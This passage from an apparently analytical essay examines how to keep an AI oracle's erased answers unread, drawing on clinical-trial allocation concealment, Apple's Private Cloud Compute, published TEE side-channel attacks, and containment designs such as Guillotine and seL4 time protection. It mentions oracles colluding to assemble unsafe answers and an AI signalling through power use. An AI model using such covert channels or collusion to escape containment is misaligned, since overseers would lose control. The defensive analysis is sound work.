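Few of these people seem to have wanted to falsify a result. Schulz did not ask about motives, but from what participants volunteered he concluded that many did not understand the damage they were doing. One wanted to practise a particular operation. *Planning a clinical research study* describes junior doctors who read envelopes against a bright light to avoid troubling their seniors late at night with the more complicated treatment.

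### How much poor concealment distorts results

Schulz also worked on a companion study, *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), which compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (studies that pool trials of the same treatment). Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit by 41%, and trials with unclearly described concealment by 30%.

These percentages refer to odds ratios. The odds of a bad outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 0.8 means the treatment cuts those odds by 20%. An exaggeration of 41% multiplies the odds ratio by 0.59, so a treatment that really cuts the odds by 20% would appear to cut them by 53%.

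Later and larger studies found less distortion. Wood, Egger and colleagues found an average distortion of 17% in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials* (2008). Savović, Jones and colleagues found 7% in a larger database in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012). Two reviews that pooled such studies reached similar figures. Page, Higgins and colleagues found 10% in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), and Wang, Parpia and colleagues found 8% in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (2024).

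| Source | Evidence | Odds ratio multiplied by | Apparent size of a true 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empirical evidence of bias*, inadequate concealment | 250 trials, including the unclear ones | 0.59 | 53% |
| *Empirical evidence of bias*, unclear concealment | The same 250 trials | 0.70 | 44% |
| Wood and colleagues | 804 trials | 0.83 | 34% |
| Savović and colleagues | Database of 1,973 trials | 0.93 | 26% |
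| Page and colleagues | Seven studies | 0.90 | 28% |
| Wang, Parpia and colleagues | Review of 41 studies | 0.92 | 26% |

The rows overlap, because the later collections reuse data from the earlier ones.

Part of the difference comes from the medical fields studied. The 1995 study covered only pregnancy and childbirth. In the database of Savović and colleagues, the exaggeration was 17% in that field but 2% in heart and circulation trials.

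The kind of outcome may matter too. Wood and colleagues found an exaggeration of 31% when the outcome depended on judgement, such as a patient's own report, and none when the outcome was death. A collection with many trials that count deaths would therefore show a small average exaggeration. This explanation is less secure than it once looked, because *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savovic, Turner and colleagues, 2018) found no consistent difference between subjective outcomes and deaths.

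The early estimate may also have been unusually high. When Savović and colleagues left out the meta-analyses that Wood and colleagues had used, which included the 1995 data, the exaggeration fell to 2%. Zero was well within the margin of error.

Poor reporting could hide a larger effect. In 69% of the trials that Savović and colleagues could classify for concealment, the method was unclear, usually because the published paper never described it. They cite one study in which more than three-quarters of trials with unclear methods had in fact used adequate ones. Counting adequately concealed trials as inadequate would shrink the apparent effect. But this misclassification can't be the whole explanation, because trials with clearly inadequate concealment exaggerated benefits by 5%, slightly less than the 8% for unclear ones.

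Peeking at the list may not cause all of the measured bias. Steering healthier patients towards one treatment should affect death rates as well as patients' reports. Wood and colleagues suspect that some of the bias arises later, when people who know which treatment a patient received judge the result. About three-quarters of the well-concealed trials in their data were also blinded, compared with half of the others.

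These figures are averages over trials in which somebody could have looked, including perhaps many in which nobody did. A small average is therefore compatible with severe distortion in a minority of trials. If one in six were as distorted as the inadequately concealed trials in the 1995 study and the rest were not distorted at all, the average distortion would be about 8%.

### Taking the list out of people's hands

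Central randomisation is the main replacement for envelopes. The recruiter telephones a trials office or logs in to its website, registers the patient, and only then learns the treatment. Under pharmacy control, a pharmacist holds the list and hands out the assigned drug. For trials that still use envelopes, Schulz recommends putting carbon paper inside and writing the patient's name on the outside before opening, so that the name transfers to the card and leaves an audit trail.

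*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hernia trial that used envelopes to conceal allocations for the first 327 patients and a central telephone line for a similar number afterwards. The new operation probably required a longer anaesthetic, so surgeons had a reason to keep older people away from it. Under the envelope system, three of the five busiest clinicians had much younger patients in the new-operation group than in the other group. For one clinician, the median ages were 33 and 69.

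The age differences disappeared after the change, which is encouraging. But the telephone system also adjusted its allocations to keep the groups balanced by age, which would have reduced the differences somewhat even if concealment had not improved. The envelope numbers are better evidence of what had gone wrong before. One surgeon never used envelopes 3, 11 and 16, and used others out of order.

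Central control can also fail. Schulz heard a couple of accounts of doctors who phoned the central office and got the next few allocations in one call. In another trial, a pharmacy that charged $150 per patient for randomisation ran out of one of the two drugs one weekend. The pharmacists gave everyone the other drug "to avoid slowing enrollment". They didn't understand what the list was for, though they had no wish to see it or influence the result.

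Some trials still use envelopes to conceal allocations. Clark, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Envelope use and reporting in randomised controlled trials*, found them in 29 of 338 trials published in four leading medical journals in 2017 and 2018. Only seven of the 29 reports gave enough detail for a reader to judge how well the allocations were concealed. Of the 12 teams that explained their choice, five mentioned the budget. Others needed an allocation within minutes or worked where the internet was unreliable.

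### What carries over to an oracle's operators

An encrypted store of erased answers is more like a central trials office than a box of envelopes, so the crudest kinds of peeking would not work. An oracle operator may also be tempted less often than a trial recruiter, who has a reason to look at every patient's allocation, because the operator loses only about one answer in a hundred.

In other respects the oracle is harder to protect. A trial allocation stops being secret as soon as the patient joins, while an erased answer may have to stay sealed for months. Kennedy and colleagues could detect tampering by comparing patients' ages, but an operator who reads a forecast and sells some shares leaves no such pattern. Access records and the number of people with access therefore matter more. If ten people each had an independent 10% chance of looking during a year, the chance that at least one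 looked would be 65%.

Schulz advises that whoever prepares the allocation list should not also recruit patients, treat them or assess the results. Likewise, nobody who maintains an oracle's sealed store should be able to affect the outcomes the oracle forecasts. Schulz also expects that explaining the reason for the rule would prevent many violations. This takes little effort and would suit well-meaning operators in particular.

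### Why nobody may ask a second oracle

After an answer is erased, operators can still get one without opening anything by asking a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this.

Let E1 be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E2 the erasure of the second's. The first oracle's best answer is E(F|E1), the average outcome when nobody reads that answer. People actually want E(F|E1, E2), the average outcome when they read neither oracle's answer. If operators always ask again after an erasure, the two are related by

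E(F | E1) = P(E2 | E1) · E(F | E1, E2) + P(not E2 | E1) · E(F | E1, not E2)

Consider again the company that makes 10 if nobody reads a forecast, and 7 plus 0.6 times the forecast if people do. Suppose each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure and nobody would ask a third. The second oracle correctly answers 10, people usually read it, and the profit is then 13. So

E(F | E1) = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 13 = 12.97

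The first oracle's best answer is now 12.97, although the company would make 10 if there were no forecast. The first oracle doesn't have to reason about the second question to reach this answer, because an oracle that only learns from recorded outcomes would be trained on a profit of 13 in 99% of episodes. The damage is smaller if operators break the rule less often. If they ask again after one erasure in ten, the best answer is about 10.3.

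The first oracle's erased answer still has no effect on the profit here, so non-observation holds. The forecast is wrong because it describes a world in which people have read a different forecast.

Asking the same model again is easier and leaks more. Two copies with the same weights will usually give much the same answer, so reading the second answer is almost the same as reading the first. In this example, the effect is like a leak probability of 0.99, and ordinary regression would settle at about 17.3.

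This could happen without anyone deciding to break the rule. Much commercial software treats a missing reply as a fault and automatically resends the request. An engineer who left that feature on would make the pharmacists' mistake of keeping the service running even though this undermines the experiment.

Armstrong and O'Rourke do allow an operator to ask several different questions under a single erasure draw, with the reward

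R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

Using one draw for a group of questions is useful when the questions are related. If operators could read forecasts of a company's revenue and costs, they could roughly work out an erased profit forecast. With one draw for all three, they read either all of the forecasts or none.

### Several oracles forecasting the same thing

A firm can obey the rule and still have the same problem if another firm runs an oracle on the same question. Suppose two firms forecast the company's profit, each with its own 1% chance of erasure, and investors react to the average of the forecasts they can read. When the first firm's software erases an answer, the second firm's answer is still public 99% of the time. Each oracle therefore learns to forecast profit in a world where investors have usually read the other's forecast.

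If both oracles start at 10, each should next answer 12.97, because that is the average profit in its erased episodes. But once both publish 12.97, that average rises to 14.73, then to 15.78, and eventually to about 17.3. Although both seals work perfectly, the forecasts end up close to 17.5, the value that would come true if everybody read it. Neither oracle gains by distorting any single answer, since its own erased answers still have no effect. But the firms no longer get a forecast of what would happen if nobody published one.

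A shared random draw would solve this, because E1 and E2 would then be the same event and E(F|E1) would equal E(F|E1, E2). But competing firms would have to agree to lose their forecasts at the same time, and the draw would have to come after both oracles had answered so that neither could predict it. With independent draws, double erasures occur once in 10,000 questions, or about once every 100 days for firms that share 100 questions a day, so learning only from them would be very slow.

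Using several oracles also creates a risk for Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which limits an oracle to a short list of safe answers. Suppose the operators think any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. Each half would come from the safe list, but some of the 1,024 combinations might be unsafe, and the two oracles could collude to produce one. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this arrangement only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle.

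### Peeking and using permitted knowledge

Recruiters can sometimes learn the next allocation without looking at anything forbidden. *Randomisation methods* describes a trial that assigns patients in blocks of four, two to each treatment. A recruiter who remembers the first three treatments in a block knows the fourth. In a survey cited by Kennedy and colleagues, 16% of clinicians who had recruited for trials had kept a log of past allocations to help predict future ones. *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials* therefore argues that concealment has to prevent both observation and prediction.

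An oracle's operators are also allowed to know that an erasure has happened, which they can tell when no answer arrives. They may respond to the erasure, for example by hiring a consultant, just as investors may react to the oracle's silence. Non-observation still holds as long as they would have responded the same way to the erasure of a different answer.

| What operators do after an erasure | Does it depend on the erased answer? | Result |
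|---|---|---|
| Open the sealed file | Yes | Non-observation fails |
| Run the same model again and read the reply | In effect, yes | Much the same as reading the file |
| Ask a different, independent oracle | No | Non-observation holds, but the forecast describes the wrong world |
| Hire a consultant after every erasure | No | Non-observation holds, and the forecast assumes a consultant |
| Hire a consultant only if the machine ran for a long time | Yes, if longer answers take longer | Non-observation fails |

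The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make in good faith, because the operators would be using only a running time they were allowed to see. An organisation could avoid it by deciding in advance what to do after an erasure and doing it every time. For instance, a human analyst who had seen none of the oracle's answers on the subject could write a replacement forecast. Operators would then have a forecast to use and less reason to look for the erased answer.

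## Private Cloud Compute and confidential GPUs: promises not to retain or read

Rules against reading users' data matter less if the people who run the machine cannot read that data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024, is the strongest attempt so far to run a large AI service this way. Apple devices use it for tasks too demanding to run locally, such as summarising an email, and Apple promises that only the user can read the data.

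Ordinary encryption cannot keep this promise. A messaging service can deliver text that it can't read, but in practice a language model needs readable text, so the server has to decrypt the user's words. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first description of the system, sets five requirements for what happens around that moment:

- The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
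- Technology enforces the guarantees, so they don't depend on company policy.
- Staff have no privileged access to a running server, even during an outage.
- An attacker cannot single out one user's data without attacking the system as a whole.
- Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it.

Several of Apple's examples of what can go wrong are honest mistakes, such as an administrator copying user data while backing up a live server during an outage, or a software update adding more logging. A contract for zero data retention prohibits this copying and logging but doesn't stop them from happening by accident.

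### One request, from encryption to deletion

Suppose an iPhone user asks for a summary of a long email.

1. The phone asks for available servers, which Apple calls nodes. Its messages pass through a relay that another company runs, so Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking returns a small set of nodes.
2. The phone checks each node's attestation, a signed hardware report of which software the node is running. It refuses to send data to a node whose software is not on a public list.
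3. The phone encrypts the email so that only those nodes can read it.
4. A node decrypts the email and the model writes the summary. The node has no remote login, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and measurements in formats that Apple approved in advance can leave it.
5. The node returns the summary, and its software deletes the request.
6. When the node next restarts, its security chip picks new random keys for the disk and forgets the old ones. Anything still on the disk becomes unreadable.

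Different parts of this sequence rest on different foundations.

| Protection | What enforces it | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only the selected nodes can decrypt the email | Encryption, with the node's key locked in a security chip | Apple designed the chip and certified the node |
| The phone rejects unlisted software | Code on the phone | Apple wrote that code and controls its updates |
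| The node runs only approved programs | Hardware checks at startup, then signature checks on all code | Apple decides what to approve |
| Apple can't see the phone's internet address | A separate company's relay | The two companies don't pool their records |
| The node deletes the email after replying | Code | The code finds every copy |
| Logs contain no user text | Code that lets only approved fields out | Apple's reviewers approved harmless fields |
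| Data left on the disk becomes unreadable | Hardware, at the next restart | The chip really forgets the key |

Deletion is the weakest protection here. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request it has decrypted. Apple seems to expect deletion to fail sometimes, because the system periodically replaces the memory areas that handle user data in case any data unexpectedly remains. The dozens of leftover prompts in llama.cpp suggest this precaution is sensible.

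### What outsiders could check

Apple publishes the program files of every PCC release and can't remove a release from the public list without detection. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced more resources for researchers, such as tools for running a virtual node on a Mac and the source code of some components, including the filter on outgoing logs. If a court ordered Apple to start saving requests, Apple would have to add the new software to the list before phones would connect to it.

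But the check is incomplete. Apple's builds are not reproducible, so a researcher can't compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the program on the server. Much of the code is also available only in compiled form, which takes far longer to understand than source code.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that the live service did not always match Apple's documents and code. PCC uses anonymous tokens to confirm that a request comes from a legitimate device. The researchers could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The service also accepted a longer-lived token after they had blanked out its signature. The published source code includes a check of that signature, but the check seems to be inactive in the live service.

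None of these faults exposed the text of a request, and the blanked token worked only alongside a valid one-time token. But the discrepancy is worrying for a promise about logging, because someone reading the source code would have concluded that the check was running. Settings might explain the discrepancy. Apple's security guide describes properties that can change a node's behaviour at run time, according to a copy of its contents page kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents. An auditor therefore has to examine the settings as well as the code.

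Dittmar and colleagues tested the promise not to retain requests by looking for signs of earlier requests in later replies. They found none in experiments from December 2025 to early March 2026. This is a noninterference test in which the earlier requests are the secret and the later replies are the observer's view. The result is good evidence that the model wasn't using old requests, but a system with a hidden archive would also pass if the archive never influenced a reply. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) asks whether PCC can prove that Apple doesn't use photographs for learning. Attestation can identify the program that received a photograph, but someone still has to work out everything the program does with it.

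In 2026, a security researcher found a serious flaw in the software that starts a PCC node. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw let the researcher send a node's telemetry, its measurements of its own work, to an outside server. The researcher demonstrated this in Apple's research environment. Apple paid $150,000 for the finding and fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, includes Apple's warning that an attacker in "a privileged network position" might have been able to leak sensitive information.

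Apple's openness worked here, since an outsider found the problem with tools Apple had supplied. But the flawed software was on the approved list. A phone checks that a node runs listed software, and it can't tell whether that software contains an undiscovered mistake.

### Google's servers and Gemini-based models

PCC originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. The Next Web reported that the rebuilt Siri uses a Gemini-based model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Simple requests stay on the device, and moderately complex ones still go to Apple's servers.

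Apple still decides which software may run, but it no longer makes all the hardware, so it added safeguards. An append-only public ledger lists every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, attestation must rely on security hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

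Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes a scale for the security of cloud AI that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented at a conference that month. Level 0 relies largely on company policy. Level 1 adds a sealed environment that outsiders can audit, and level 2 adds public verification and anonymous users. Only level 3, where Apple places PCC, requires defences against sophisticated side channels and tampered hardware. The scale is Apple's own and puts its product at the top, but the order seems right. An ordinary service with a zero-retention contract would be at level 0.

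The PCC guide's contents page now lists an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state", so a node can retain a limited amount of information from one message to the next.

### What trusted execution environments hide

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor blocks other software from reading the area's memory and encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip.

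Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. Its newer TDX protects an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes TDX as combining isolation, memory encryption and remote attestation. PCC on Google's servers uses TDX.

A large model also needs a GPU. A confidential GPU blocks the host (the computer it is installed in) from reading its memory and encrypts the data sent between them. NVIDIA supplies its Blackwell chips to PCC with this feature enabled. *Confidential LLM Inference (2025)* argues that TEEs are currently the only practical way to protect a language model's work in the cloud. It also finds that protected CPUs can be more cost-efficient than confidential NVIDIA H100 GPUs. An oracle that writes only a few short answers a day might therefore do without a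 GPU, which would leave fewer parts to trust.

Attestation lets a remote computer check a machine's software before sending it secrets. At startup, the machine's hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The remote computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one it expects. This protection depends on the signing key staying secret, because anyone who obtains the key can forge a valid attestation for a machine with no protection at all.

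These technologies hide the contents of memory, but the operator can still see when the machine is busy, how much power it draws and how much data goes in and out. Dittmar and colleagues, who were not studying leaks, measured PCC's response times. The median request took 22.4 seconds when the model got stuck in an endless loop of reasoning and 2.9 seconds when it gave no answer. These times include network delays, but anyone timing the encrypted traffic could often have told the two cases apart.

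Apple says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop side channels and other attacks from outside a protected virtual machine. PCC on Google's servers therefore also locks down, publishes and attests the host's own software. This blocks many side-channel attacks on a TEE, since most of them require hostile software on the host.

### Attacks with a soldering iron and without one

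Three research teams published physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. All three placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, and exploited the fact that current TEEs, to keep servers fast, encrypt large memories so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values, which is a particular weakness if the secret can only be "yes" or "no".

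*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, used a device costing about $50 to access memory protected by Intel's SGX and defeat attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues extracted an SGX attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this kind of attack to servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory, at a similar cost. The stolen Intel keys let the researchers pass off unprotected AI computations as running on confidential NVIDIA GPUs.

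An attack on AMD's protected virtual machines used only software. Processors count events such as completed instructions, and on the affected chips the host could read these counts while a protected machine was running. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues used the counts to recover a 4,096-bit encryption key in under eight minutes. They also recovered six-digit login codes in an average of about 31 attempts, compared with about 500,000 for blind guessing. If the remaining candidates were equally likely, the counters leaked about 14 of the code's 20 bits.

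| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | Physical access to the server, and control of the host | Protected memory on SGX; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| *WireTap* | Physical access, and control of the host | An SGX attestation key |
| *TEE.fail* | Physical access, and control of the host | Keys from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; false attestation for confidential GPUs |
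| *CounterSEVeillance* | Control of the host only | Keys and login codes from SEV-SNP |

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models, meaning that their products aren't designed to withstand them. AMD likewise said that SEV-SNP was never meant to hide the performance counters. It advised programmers to write code whose steps don't depend on secrets, and said that its Zen 5 processors can conceal the counters from the host.

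The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports three side-channel flaws in AMD's newer Zen 5 server chips that required customers to update their operating systems and restart their machines. The flaws could expose one process's data to another in the same virtual machine, which is not the boundary that SEV-SNP guards.

The vendors' threat model leaves out physical access. This is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider, because the most likely attackers are strangers on the internet, and guards keep them out of the building. But an oracle's seal has to work against the operator's own staff, some of whom have keys to the room and may also control the host. Physical access is the most obvious way for them to break the seal.

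Apple includes physical attackers in its threat model for PCC. It photographs its servers' components at high resolution before sealing them, fits a switch that reacts to tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive. It concedes that a sophisticated attacker might still extract data that a node is processing. As a remaining defence, phones spread their requests over many nodes, so an attacker who breaks into one sees a small, random share of the requests and can't choose whose.

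Although the counter attack recovers less information, it still deserves attention because an administrator could carry it out from a desk, without opening a server. How much it would reveal about an erased answer depends on the program. The counters would register little from the simple numerical grader that Dai proposed, but more from software that assembles a written answer word by word.

### Holding an answer instead of forgetting it

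PCC protects text that a user will read, but only the scoring program should read an erased answer, so the most direct adaptation would put that program in the user's place. The oracle's machine would encrypt each answer so that only a TEE running a listed scoring program could decrypt it. An administrator who copied the disk couldn't read the answers, and outsiders could check which program was allowed to decrypt them. This would guard against staff peeking much better than a locked file does.

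The long wait, however, gives an attacker more time. A PCC node might need an email for three seconds. An answer kept for three months has to be protected for about 7.8 million seconds, or 2.6 million times as long, which is plenty of time for an attacker to buy equipment and choose when to attack.

It also rules out one of PCC's best protections, the loss of the disk keys at every restart. If a machine had a 1% chance of restarting each day, only about 40% (0.99⁹⁰) of answers due to be scored after three months would last until then. As with answers disclosed to a court, these losses would be harmless only if they were unrelated to the answers' content. If some answers could crash the machine, an oracle scored by negative squared error could get the top score, zero, by writing one of them.

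So the key has to survive restarts, and the hardware has to release it only to approved software. In three months, that software will probably need a security update, which changes its fingerprint. Someone must be able to approve the new version, and could also approve one that prints the answers. In PCC, Apple has this power, and the user's phone and the public list limit what Apple can do with it unnoticed. An oracle's operator would control the machine, the scoring program and the list. The list would restrain the operator only if someone outside the organisation had to agree to each new entry.

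With only a public list, outsiders would often discover a bad update too late. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the program files behind a new entry. If an oracle operator copied that rule, it could install a dishonest scoring program on the day it received a three-month forecast, and outsiders might not be able to examine the program until the forecast was about to resolve. To prevent this, the operator would need to publish the files before using them.

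Long-term storage under this kind of protection is plausible. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory layer for Google's rival to PCC, meant to keep a person's data private across several devices. That system also stores data so that it can return it to its owner.

PCC's approved measurements would also need a fresh review. Suppose one of them is the total number of words the model writes each day. With millions of users, the total reveals almost nothing about any one reply. But the oracle in the earlier example answers only 100 questions a day, and software erases one of the answers. Anyone who has read the other 99 can subtract their lengths from the total to get the exact length of the erased one. If there are 250 possible lengths, the total leaks up to 8 bits.

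Spreading requests over many nodes gives less protection for the same reason. If all 90 waiting answers are in one store, a single break-in exposes them all. The operator could distribute them at random over 30 machines, so that an attacker who broke into one would find about three answers and have a 1-in-30 chance of getting the one they wanted. That helps only if the record of which machine holds which answer is as well protected as the answers.

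Even with all of this in place, an oracle that learns has to use the answers it was supposed to forget. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review, judged that Apple's promise to leave no trace could hold for a service that only runs a finished model. It argued that if PCC were also used for training, data would be retained and leaving no trace would probably be impossible. Scoring an erased answer and using the score to adjust the oracle is training. A TEE could carry out the whole update without showing anyone the answer, but the answer would still leave a trace in the oracle's weights.

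## An isolated oracle machine: which designs could enforce non-observation

Private Cloud Compute has to serve millions of people within seconds. An oracle might answer only a few hundred questions a day, so its operator can use defences that would be too slow for a commercial service. The simplest defence is to run the oracle on a computer that nobody else uses.

### A dedicated machine with no network

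Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sort methods for confining an AI by how much they hinder research. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment, such as a data centre in a very inaccessible place, has to hold an AI that might exploit any theoretically possible weakness. They expected researchers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. But they had little confidence in light containment, because every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years.

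A dedicated offline machine has no neighbouring customer who could time the memory controller, and it sends no packets that a network observer could measure. It doesn't hide power use, heat or electromagnetic signals from people in the building, and Babcock and colleagues mention that an AI could shape its power use to send a message. Disconnecting the machine also doesn't stop anyone from tampering with it. GPUs add to the risk because their drivers are complex programs with deep access to the hardware.

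The machine can't be completely isolated, because 99% of its answers are for people to read. Some channel has to carry those answers out without also carrying any information about the erased ones. The main drawback is that the machine would sit idle for most of the day, since 100 questions a day at 40 seconds each would take only 67 minutes.

### Guillotine, a machine built to watch

A hypervisor is software that runs other programs and supervises them. It normally shares a processor with those programs, so each leaves traces in caches that the other can detect. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes giving the hypervisor its own processor cores, caches and memory, with no wiring that would let the AI model reach them. To use a GPU, disk or network, the model must leave a request in a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out. The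 hypervisor can also pause the model's cores, clear their hidden state and cut their power.

This closes many cache channels between the model and its supervisor, but Guillotine's purpose conflicts with non-observation. The hypervisor can log the model's inputs, outputs and intermediate states for a detector to check for signs of misbehaviour. In an erased episode, that log would contain a second copy of the answer, so the operator would have to switch logging off or seal the log as carefully as the first copy.

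The detector's alarm can leak information too. If certain answers make the machine shut down, anyone who notices the shutdown learns up to one bit about the answer. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) describes a similar problem with an early security rule, which gave every new file the secrecy level of the most secret file its creator had read. The rule closed some channels but could open a new one. An oracle operator could hold back every alarm until after scoring, but would then lose the emergency stop.

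Guillotine's voting rule would be more useful for an oracle. Seven administrators control the machine. Any three can tighten its isolation, but relaxing it takes five. Suppose the same rule applied to opening the sealed store, and each administrator had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request. The chance that at least five would agree is about 0.02%. If any one of them could open the store alone, the chance of an improper opening would be 52%. If all seven have the same boss, their decisions are not independent, and 0.02% is much too low.

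Mickens and colleagues report no measurements of speed or cost. Their design needs new chips, and they accept that it would make models more expensive to run.

### Code that takes the same steps for every answer

Cryptographers protect secret keys with "constant-time" code. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, explain that, despite the name, the definition concerns a program's steps and not the time on a clock. It uses a leakage trace, which lists every memory address the program reads or writes and which way it goes at every branch. The trace leaves out the values stored at those addresses. A program is constant-time if, for all secrets a and b and every public input p,

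Trace(a, p) = Trace(b, p)

This is noninterference, with the trace as the observer's view.

The simple numerical grader that Dai proposed can easily meet this condition. An ordinary language model violates it because the model stops when the answer is complete and its vocabulary lookups depend on the words it has written. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of subnetworks also depends on those words. An operator could use a model without experts, make it write 256 tokens every time, and have it read the whole vocabulary table at each step. If answers average 64 tokens, the fixed length alone quadruples the number of tokens the model has to write.

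The definition fails for nondeterministic programs. Language models usually pick words partly at random, and a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) may choose where to put data in memory. Two runs with identical inputs can then produce different traces, so even a program that leaks nothing would fail the test. Conoly and colleagues instead require that a single function, fixed without knowledge of the secret, predict the trace from public information. In their example, a login program's trace may depend on the username but not on the passphrase. They also handle the compiler's choices and specify which of them may depend on secrets. For an oracle, the random numbers used to pick words could count as part of the secret, so that changing them must not change the trace either.

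Conoly and colleagues proved this property for core cryptographic routines, using computer-checked proofs that extend down to machine code. These routines are tiny compared with the software that runs a language model. The proofs also don't cover the hardware. Constant-time code closes channels that depend on memory addresses and branches, but it can still leak information through power use, as Fu and colleagues showed in a test on a programmable chip.

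### Rounding every run to one of a few durations

If the software can't take the same steps every time, the operator can still limit what its running time reveals by releasing output only at set times, a method called bucketing. With buckets at 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, a run that takes 22 seconds appears to take 40. An observer can distinguish only four durations, so each run leaks at most log2(4) = 2 bits through its running time. With k buckets, the limit is log2(k) bits. The same method works for file sizes.

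Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions and software erases 1% of the answers. If run times are sorted into four buckets, they leak at most 20 bits in total about the ten erased answers. With one bucket, every run appears to take 80 seconds, so timing leaks nothing.

Twenty bits would be a small fraction of the information in ten long reports, but it is twice what an observer needs to learn ten yes-or-no answers. Even two buckets could fully reveal a yes-or-no answer if one of the two answers always took longer. For very short answers, only a single bucket gives a useful guarantee.

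Terauchi and Antonopoulos show in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* that repeated runs can defeat bucketing. In their example, an observer chooses which bit of a secret affects the next running time, so n runs are enough to reveal an n-bit secret even with only two buckets. An observer gets one measurement from an erased question that the oracle answers only once, but could get many if the oracle reran it in different ways. Terauchi and Antonopoulos also prove that bucketing can protect a system if its timing doesn't depend on what the observer asks, and that a system with a constant-time part may need buckets only for the rest. An oracle whose grader runs in constant time could therefore use buckets only for the language model.

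Buckets slow the machine down. If runs average 20 seconds, 1,000 questions take 5.6 hours without buckets and 22 hours with a single 80-second bucket. The machine also has to keep working until the 80 seconds are over, because otherwise someone with a power meter could see when the real computation stopped. Software must cut off any run that would take longer than 80 seconds.

In 1975, Steven Lipner warned that closing Lampson's covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to Hook's lecture slides *Confinement* (2007). Making every run four times as long would be unreasonable for a commercial chatbot, but it could be acceptable for an oracle with its own machine, where 22 hours of work still fits into a day.

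### Time protection in the seL4 kernel

Even a dedicated machine runs several programs. One sends out the answers that people may read, and it must not learn anything about the erased ones from traces that the oracle leaves in the processor. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, built a defence against this into seL4, a small operating-system kernel known for its machine-checked security proofs. The kernel does four main things:

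1. It gives each program memory addresses that use separate regions of the large caches.
2. It gives each program its own copy of the kernel, since the kernel's code and data also leave traces in the caches.
3. When a processor core switches from one program to another, the kernel clears the small caches and other hidden state in that core.
4. It waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, because clearing takes longer when a cache holds unsaved data.

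Ge and colleagues tested this with a program that deliberately signalled to another. The table gives some of their results for an x86 processor, in thousandths of a bit per observation. The last column shows how large a leak could appear through sampling error alone.

| Channel | Without protection | With protection | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared kernel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
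| Time taken to clear the caches | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

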